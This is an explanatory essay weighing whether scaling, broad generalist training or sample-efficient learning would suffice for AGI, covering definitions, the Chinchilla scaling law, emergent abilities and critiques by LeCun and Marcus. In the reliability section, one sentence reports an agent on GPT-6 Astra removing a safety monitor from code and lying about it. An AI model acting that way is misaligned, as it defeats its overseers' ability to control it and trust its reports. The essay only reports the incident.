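# Is Scaling, a Generalist Agent or Sample-Efficient Learning Enough for AGI?

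## What the three claims say, and what it would mean for one factor to be sufficient

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches capable people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001, according to *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg. Some researchers think AGI already exists. Others think something is still missing, but disagree about what. Three of the proposed answers are that a single factor would be enough: more scale, a broader range of training, or faster learning. This is a much stronger claim than that the factor would help.

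The systems in dispute are mostly neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the values of these parameters. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token over a huge body of text. Its average error is called the loss, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded actions more likely.

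The scaling claim is that present methods need only more parameters, data and compute to reach AGI. Branwen (2020) made this case in *The scaling hypothesis*, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than ten times the size of any neural network trained before it. The jump in size did not bring the diminishing returns that many people had expected, and Branwen inferred that networks keep generalising and showing new abilities as their data and compute increase.

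The generalist claim is that one agent trained on enough different tasks is sufficient for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig came close to it in 2023, when they argued that the language models of that year were already AGIs. They considered generality the key property and said the models had it because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, handle more than text and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues answer that breadth has to come with a level of performance, and that a model that writes code but is not reliably correct does not perform well enough. More recently, OpenAI president Greg Brockman has bet on a single system. He told an interviewer in spring 2026 that speech, image generation and text are "all kind of one model", R&D World reported.

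The sample-efficiency claim is that the missing piece is a machine that learns new things from little data. It is based on the definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The claim also assumes that everything else AGI needs is already in place, which Chollet did not claim in 2019.

### Three definitions of AGI, and a machine that divides them

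In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economists can measure economic value, but the definition leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) remark in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. They also object that a system has economic value only once someone deploys it, so a machine able to do the work would fail the test if the law kept it out of the workplace. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy.

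Morris and colleagues define AGI along two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance runs from "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), "Expert" (the 90th) and "Virtuoso" (the 99th) to "Superhuman". Generality is either narrow or general, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they rated the leading language models as Emerging AGI. They also placed rival definitions on the same grid, equating Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard with Emerging AGI and the OpenAI charter's with Virtuoso AGI, three levels higher.

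Chollet argues that no list of skills, however long, can establish that a system is general. A developer can give a system skill at any known task by building in knowledge beforehand or adding training data, so its score doesn't show how it would cope with something new. Chollet looks instead at how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills across some range of tasks, which makes generality a matter of degree.

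Suppose developers train a system on 10,000 tasks that together make up most of the paid work in the economy. It does every one of them unsupervised and better than 95% of skilled people. To learn a task outside the list, it needs a million worked examples and two months of retraining, while a competent person would need an afternoon.

This system is an AGI under the OpenAI charter's definition, at least until the mix of paid work changes. Its performance is Expert on the grid of Morris and colleagues, but they call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite of generality, so the system counts as narrow AI despite being extremely versatile. It might still count as general on a lenient reading, since Morris and colleagues leave open whether any particular ability is compulsory. The case also supports a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who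 argue that a scale with only "narrow" and "general" on it cannot be used to show how broad a system is, and propose five levels instead.

Chollet would reject the system outright. He describes a lookup table that finds the stored situation closest to each new one and returns the action recorded for it. Such a table barely generalises, yet it can master any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited data. The imagined system may be little more than a very large version of this table.

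Real systems have shown a milder form of the same profile. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play, and Chollet points out that it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of DeepMind's MuZero, which could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th.

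The opposite machine, which learns anything as fast as a gifted student but so far knows nothing, is just as hard to classify. Chollet's measure favours it, but the charter excludes it until it has learned a trade. Anyone who takes AGI to mean matching capable people across nearly all intellectual tasks will probably want to reject both machines, the expert because it can't pick up unfamiliar work as capable people do, and the student because it can't do any of the work yet. Chollet's definition is also open to doubt on its own terms. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion reduces to it.

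Forecasts for AGI differ by decades depending on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here. R&D World notes that his standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

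### Necessary, sufficient, and three meanings of "only"

A factor is necessary for AGI if every AGI must have it, and sufficient if anything that has it must be an AGI. Chollet illustrates the difference when he calls learning a necessary condition for acquiring new skills but adds that training on data does not guarantee intelligence. People most easily confuse the two when they argue from history. If every advance of the past decade used more compute, that is some evidence that compute is necessary, but it doesn't show whether compute would have produced those advances without the new methods that arrived in the same years.

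"Only X is missing" has three meanings, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from people defending one while their opponents attack another.

Hardly anyone who says that X is enough for AGI can mean X and nothing else. Chips with no learning method running on them learn nothing, and Branwen assumes a type of network that can make use of more data. Sample efficiency alone is not enough either. A program that could learn any board game from three matches, but could learn nothing else, would be an efficient but narrow system. That is why Chollet ties generality to the range of tasks as well as to efficiency.

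On the last-ingredient reading, X is enough if adding it to what exists today would produce AGI. Most people in all three camps seem to mean this. Sarma and colleagues describe the scaling camp as holding that current architectures will reach AGI with enough compute and data, "appropriate scaffolding" such as tools and step-by-step reasoning, and incremental architectural improvements. (The description is a composite, and language models drafted most of the RAND text before researchers checked it.) Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think the last ingredient had already been added by 2023. The last-ingredient form of the sample-efficiency claim is that today's systems have the knowledge and skills and lack only the ability to learn new ones quickly. A last-ingredient claim needs a date because "today's methods" refers to different things in 2020 and 2026, so the claim could have been false when Branwen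 wrote and be true now.

A factor can also be sufficient in principle, whatever resources it would take. This standard is very easy to meet. Chollet's lookup table would be enough, in principle, for any task that someone could sample densely, but no one could build such a table for the world at large. An advocate of scaling who answers each failure with "at some size it would work" has switched to this meaning, perhaps without noticing, and is no longer predicting what will happen.

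The three claims are compatible as stated, since more than one factor can be sufficient. For example, scaling might produce sample-efficient learning, in which case the scaling camp and the sample-efficiency camp would both be right. Their claims conflict only if sample-efficient learning is necessary for AGI and scaling does not produce it.

### How far the word "scaling" stretches

In 2020 scaling meant more parameters, more data and more compute for pretraining. Developers have since invested heavily in RL, inference compute (letting a trained model run for longer on a problem) and running many agents in parallel, and people call all of this scaling too.

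"Effective compute", a widely used measure, includes the effect of new ideas as well. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, which means that a given result takes a third of the compute one year later. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Hardware and investment alone give 3.75, so on a logarithmic scale about 45 per cent of the growth comes from better methods. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a stock of chips will be able to do, and Genewein and colleagues stress how uncertain each factor is and treat changes of paradigm as a separate route. But using this growth as evidence that scale is sufficient would be circular, because the estimate already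 includes the inventions that scale was supposed to make unnecessary.

If "scaling" covers every new method, no result can count against the claim that scaling is enough. Suppose plain pretrained models stop improving, but models with RL added keep improving. Someone who counts RL as scaling would call this a success for scaling. If the RL models stalled too, that person would count the next addition as scaling. The claim then means only that whatever turns out to be enough will be enough. In practice, scale and research can be hard to separate. According to R&D World, Brockman described a new OpenAI pretraining run, codenamed Spud, as the product of "maybe two years' worth of research", so any gain from that model would come from both.

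Critics of scaling can do the same thing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit representations of a situation that a program can manipulate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he found it vindicating that the system builds such models in some of its most impressive computations. His remarks are quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread. An advocate of scaling could just as easily claim GPT-6 Astra as support.

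Fixed-recipe scaling is the version of the scaling claim that evidence can test. Resources grow, while the architecture, the training method and the kind of data stay as they were on a stated date. Scaling then includes giving a GPT-3-style model a hundred times more text and compute, letting a model reason for longer if it can already make use of the time, and running a thousand copies instead of ten. Adding RL, training a model to use longer reasoning, and introducing a new scheme for dividing work among copies all change the recipe. Some cases are borderline, such as a better filter for the training text, and each new recipe can be put through the same test afterwards. Few people hold the claim in this strict form, however. The scaling camp in the RAND survey also expects algorithmic improvements, but calls them incidental compared with the effect of more compute. This looser claim can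 still be checked, because it compares quantities.

Even with a fixed recipe, the claim that scale is enough for AGI may be unfalsifiable. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis, which an experiment can refute, is that a model's error falls as a power law of compute, so that each doubling of compute cuts the error by the same fraction. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider it unfalsifiable because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. The claim that scale is enough for AGI needs something like the strong hypothesis, since a low error at predicting text does not guarantee any particular ability.

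### What would refute a sufficiency claim

Logically, one system that has X but is not an AGI refutes the claim that X is sufficient for AGI.

All three factors, however, come in degrees. A defender of one of the claims asserts that there is some threshold *x*\* of the factor above which every system is an AGI. A failure at amount *x* shows only that *x*\* is higher than *x*, so until someone specifies *x*\*, the defender can respond to each failure by saying that the amount was too small. For example, Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a deep-learning model to learn to drive by plain supervised training, but a defender can always propose 300 million.

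This reply is sometimes correct. Before GPT-3, those who asked for a larger model were right, despite others' predictions of diminishing returns. But people can give this reply whether or not it is true. Marcus complains that for a quarter of a century he has heard that a little more data would settle things by next year.

A defender of scaling can make the claim testable by saying in advance how much scaling would be enough. Sarma and colleagues come close to this. They say the most informative evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and from whether the gains there carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task. But they write only that a plateau would strengthen the case against sufficiency, so a defender could still argue that a $100 billion run is needed.

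The other half of the test, whether AGI is absent, can also be disputed. Morris and colleagues think that failing a few tasks people can typically do is enough to deny a system a given level. They don't fix the share of tasks it must pass, but guess that it will be very high and probably not 100 per cent, since individual people have gaps too. Brockman expects an AGI within a couple of years that will still be "jagged", superhuman at some things and poor at others, so he could accept a critic's counterexample as one of its gaps. Better tests would leave less room for such disagreement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the Levels framework, finds that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines robustly with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes using a well-educated adult as the standard for comparison.

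Unlike the other two claims, the sample-efficiency claim has a natural threshold, which is human performance. "Enough" can mean needing no more data than a person with comparable prior knowledge, across the whole range of things people learn. The claim would be false if a machine met that standard, had the time and material to learn, and still could not do what capable people do. Testing the claim this way requires building such a machine first.

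## The argument that scaling is enough

The argument that scaling is enough for AGI has four premises:

1. A model's loss falls predictably as its parameters, training data and compute grow.
2. Lower loss brings more general ability.
3. Nothing AGI needs lies outside what the training objective rewards. (The objective is whatever training pushes the model to do better, such as predicting the next token.)
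4. Developers can reach the scale this takes.

The conclusion follows only if models gain enough ability before the loss can fall no further. The fourth premise depends on money, chips, electricity and data, and it could fail even if the other three hold.

The evidence that loss falls predictably is much stronger than the evidence for the argument's other claims, but it is easily mistaken for support for them. Scaling laws are fitted formulas, and the best-known ones predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute. The claim that general ability rises as loss falls needs separate evidence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, combines the two claims when he writes in an essay on AI and politics that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power".

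### Sutton, Branwen and Amodei

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress levelled off, and more general methods that used far more computation overtook these programs. A program using deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs that combined search with learning from self-play beat top Go players some twenty years later. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it win in the long run. He names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem able to use more computation without limit.

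Sutton's conclusion is weaker than the claim that scaling is enough. He compares general methods with hand-built ones and finds that the general ones work better, but he doesn't say that any existing method will reach AGI. In each of his cases, somebody first had to find a method that could make use of the computation. It also isn't clear that language models count as general methods in his sense. He wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. Sutton is sceptical of language models, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in 2025.

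Branwen's version does make scale sufficient. *The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, once researchers have an architecture that they can apply to almost anything, they need only train larger and larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it. Branwen compares this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. The weak form, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind as it was in 2020, says that AGI needs the right algorithms, invented piece by piece, and that each piece then improves with scale. On that view scale is necessary and research still decides the outcome. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same two labels differently: their weak hypothesis is only about the error curve.)

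Amodei had reached a similar view by 2017, in a memo to his OpenAI colleagues called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Roose published its first ten pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Amodei argued that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from training "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" in a rich environment. He compared this to making a snowflake by setting the temperature, pressure and humidity, supplying enough water and waiting, rather than by assembling bits of ice with tweezers.

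He restated the hypothesis in a February 2026 interview, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that seven things matter and that clever techniques beyond them matter little. The seven are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can "scale to the moon", and two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. Amodei had seen little since 2017 that contradicted this, and RL now showed the same steady gains as pretraining. Scores on mathematics contests, for instance, rise log-linearly with the length of RL training, so each doubling of that length adds about the same number of points.

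Amodei's list allows more changes to training than fixed-recipe scaling does. It includes the breadth of the data and the choice of objective, which affect what kind of training a model gets, and a laboratory could change both without contradicting him. So the hypothesis fits the past decade well, but partly because it would also have fitted several other ways the decade could have gone.

### Loss falls predictably with scale

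The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

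E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because a writer could have continued most sentences in several ways, and E estimates this uncertainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. These terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents a and b. Both exponents are well below 1, so progress is slow, and halving the part of the loss above E takes roughly 90 times the compute.

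Hoffmann and colleagues tested the approach by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens.

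DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was four times larger than Chinchilla but had seen much less text. Training the two took about the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The formula predicts that Chinchilla should perform better than Gopher, and it did. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got about 67 per cent right and Gopher 60 per cent. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

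The constants are less precise than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a published plot and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and quite different values for the data term. Their version predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla itself, which is close to the original prediction. But the part of that loss that further scaling could remove falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. The law is reliable near the scale of models that researchers have trained, but much less reliable for estimating the loss floor.

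Scaling laws predict loss very well for models near those they were fitted to, and few other quantities in AI are so predictable. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted the finished model's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The law predicts a model's average error on text like its training data, but not which abilities the model will have at a given loss. Its constants are specific to one architecture, dataset and tokenizer, and must be refitted when any of these changes. The formula also assumes that training data isn't repeated, and it leaves out RL and longer reasoning, which account for much of what developers now do.

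In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare models by the logarithm of their perplexity, which is the same as their loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's because the test material is different, so the two sets cannot be compared.

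In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Up to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after February 2026 by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The earlier slope is surprisingly shallow. It amounts to about 0.07 over more than three years, less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, so the typical OpenAI release between GPT-4 and the start of 2026 cannot have improved much on this measure.

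*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) argues that loss is still falling, and its figures support this. They are less useful as a test of the scaling law because they show loss against time, not compute. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation. If research contributed much of the acceleration, methods changed along with scale.

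### Lower loss brings more general ability

To explain why a program that only predicts text would learn to reason, Branwen follows its prediction error as it falls during training. The error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

A model that guesses blindly among 256 possible characters has an error of 8 bits per character. It soon learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters, which reduces the error to about 5 bits. Learning spelling and common words reduces it to 3 or 4 bits, and learning which words tend to occur together reduces it to just under 3. The model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits.

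After that, the easy gains are gone. To predict better, the model has to keep track of who is alive in a story, or account for the fact that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer. By Branwen's figures, people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and the gap between the model's score and theirs contains everything the model still fails to understand. These last gains look tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, rather than guessing at random between "he" and "she", improves a model's score by less than 0.02 bits per character.

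A model could also lower its error by memorising, but Branwen argues that this stops working when the data are varied enough. A network can store tens of thousands of sums as a table, and early in training that may be the quickest way to predict them, but it can't store every sum on the internet. A procedure for adding takes up less room than such a table and makes fewer mistakes, so with enough examples training favours the procedure. Amodei told Patel he saw something similar when OpenAI moved from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem.

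Branwen had doubts about the argument even while making it. Perfect prediction would require understanding, but many methods that solve AI in theory need impossible amounts of computing. The subtle signals might be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind by learning new tasks from a few examples. As far as Branwen knew, nobody had predicted at what scale that would happen.

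The comparison with people has held up badly. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predict the next token worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model that reasoned far worse than people do. The model could make up for what it didn't understand with better statistics about wording, and the average error doesn't distinguish between the two. So a model can reach human-level loss without human-level ability. Lower loss may still bring more ability, but the loss alone doesn't show how much is left to learn.

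#### The dispute over emergent abilities

If ability rose smoothly as loss fell, developers could forecast it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which ability apparently didn't rise smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. On MMLU, for example, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times that compute did far better.

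Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities can seem to emerge suddenly because of how tests are scored. If an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and only a perfect answer counts, then the expected score is *p*^10, assuming independent errors. The model scores 0.1 per cent when *p* is 0.5, 11 per cent when it is 0.8 and about 60 per cent when it is 0.95, so a steady improvement in *p* can look like a sudden leap. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the scores rose gradually instead of jumping.

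All-or-nothing scoring explains much of the suddenness, but knowing this helps less with prediction than it first seems to, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with nine out of ten digits right. Scoring also doesn't seem to explain all of the suddenness. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at equal loss. On several tests, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under smoother scoring. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, which is good evidence for a link between loss and ability.

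The link between scale and performance is much looser for any one task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found predictable improvement in only 39 per cent of cases. In the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse with scale. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. The models in these experiments were small by current standards, and averages over many tasks are usually smoother. But AGI has to cover nearly all intellectual tasks, so a good average with unpredictable gaps would not be enough.

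Pachocki ties abilities to loss at a much larger scale. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models with a loss below 0.8 had what he calls "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics". OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and it began to get solutions after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

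The sequence is striking, but OpenAI did not predict it. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know which. The later models also had more RL and reasoned for longer, so the fall in loss can't explain all of their gains. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the post acknowledges that perplexity doesn't map directly onto tasks and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

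Predictions about which ability will emerge next have had mixed results. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen (2022) predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by images subtly altered to deceive them. Branwen also expected continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, to come naturally once models trained online. In notes added later, Branwen conceded that the first prediction remained unproven and that nobody yet used continual learning in practice, but said that research continued to support the idea.

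These results support a loose version of the premise. As loss has fallen, models have become more capable, across a wider range of tasks, than most people expected. No one has shown that the missing abilities will appear at any particular loss, or that they will appear at all.

### Nothing AGI needs lies outside the training objective

Even if the loss keeps falling and models keep gaining abilities, AGI could still need something that large language models (LLMs) never learn from predicting text. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has argued this for years. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever also thinks that scaling alone is no longer the way forward, though for different reasons.

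LeCun thinks an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. The agent can then plan by trying out several courses of action in the model and choosing the one with the best result. He doubts that text can teach an agent such a model, because much of what people know about the physical world is never written down. A language model also produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of sending the answer off course, a 500-token answer stays on course less than 1 per cent of the time.

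His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One network, an encoder, turns part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it, and a second encoder does the same for a missing or later part. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second list from the first, and training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the real one. Because the system predicts descriptions rather than pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The designers have to prevent the encoders from giving everything the same description, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

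To plan with such a system, developers also give the predictor possible actions. It estimates the result of each sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence that ends closest to its goal. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a system like this at Meta, called V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using it could pick up and move objects it had not encountered before. LeCun's company AMI Labs now wants to extend the idea beyond the physical world, to the planning that office work needs. For now, the planning is limited to fairly short, specific tasks, according to Transformer. V-JEPA 2 shows that LeCun's approach can work on a small scale, but it doesn't rule out that text prediction could achieve the same.

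Experiments on what models learn from text-style prediction have had mixed results. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it developed a simple world model. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to match a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position.

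In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a similar network on directions from New York taxi rides. The network almost always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers was full of impossible roads, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours. It had predicted well in familiar conditions without learning a coherent map. Both networks were far smaller than current models, so a defender of scaling can reasonably hope that more varied data would force a network to learn a coherent map, as in Branwen's example of addition.

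Proponents of scaling more often reply that models are no longer trained only to predict text. They are also trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which Amodei described to Patel as another objective that can keep scaling. RL directly rewards planning. It also rewards noticing and correcting mistakes, which LeCun's calculation about 500 tokens does not account for.

Models' achievements in 2026 make it very hard to maintain that they cannot plan. In late November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If that report holds up, a system built on a language model helped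 to carry out one of the longest chains of reasoning ever written. But these systems also rely on reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning, and this one had a mathematician to work with. The result therefore counts heavily against LeCun's view of where language models would stall, but it doesn't show that predicting text is enough.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to RL, because a program can check whether a proof is correct. Much of what people do has no such test. Amodei put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. When Patel pressed him, he said that his one basic uncertainty, apart from wars and other disruptions, was about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He said that skills from checkable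 tasks already carry over substantially to these. Patel replied that if models generalised as people do, the distinction would hardly matter. The premise depends more on whether skills carry over in this way than on planning, because nobody can directly reward a skill they can't score.

#### Marcus and the problem of reliability

Gary Marcus objects that scaling improves models' average performance without making them dependable. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he wrote that the measures that improve with scale don't capture genuine comprehension. His objection goes back to the 1990s, when he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it failed to copy the final 1. A person would have seen that the rule was to repeat the input, but the network had learned only what the examples had in common. Marcus concludes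 that networks handle cases like those in their training data but can't be trusted with the rest, so he calls for symbolic models.

Today's models copy odd numbers without trouble, so a forecast based on that network would have badly underestimated them. But the complaint about reliability doesn't depend on that example. A worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Unless a system catches its own errors, it needs a very low error rate to work unsupervised, and rare errors hardly affect the average loss.

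Theory suggests that the pretraining objective causes one kind of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) considered arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which can't be inferred from any pattern. They argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A larger model trained on the same text would have the same problem. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests give no marks for that, so developers who train for high scores end up teaching their models to guess.

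Kalai and colleagues think that changing how tests are marked would help a lot, so these errors are not a permanent limit on language models. But the errors do count against the claim that the same training with more resources would be enough. Reliability also includes doing the job as instructed, and the models of 2026 still fall short of that. The Vanguard USA reported that OpenAI said in October that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

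## How much of the progress so far is due to scale

The best support for the scaling claim is that models have become far more capable since GPT-3 as developers have used far more compute. But developers also made other changes over that period. GPT-3 was a plain pretrained network that began its answer straight away. The leading models of 2026 were trained on better-filtered text, have a modified architecture, went through a long stage of RL and can reason at length before they answer.

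Compute and research have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a model's ability is *a* times the logarithm of its compute plus *b* times the years of research behind it, and the logarithm of compute rises by *g* a year. Ability then rises by *ag* + *b* a year. Past progress shows only this sum, so it could have come entirely from compute (*b* = 0) or entirely from research (*a* = 0). To separate the two effects, researchers need models for which compute and research moved separately, such as an old design trained with a modern compute budget. Hardly anyone builds one at full size, because no company wants to spend a hundred million dollars on an outdated model.

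### How much models have improved

Single tests are little use for tracking progress over several years, because models tend to reach top marks within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* points out. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many tests, currently 41, in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles comparing students who sat two different exams. The marks of students who sat both show which exam was harder, so students who sat only one can also be compared.

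For each test, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test, and s how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Epoch chooses all the values together so that the curves match the observed scores as closely as possible.

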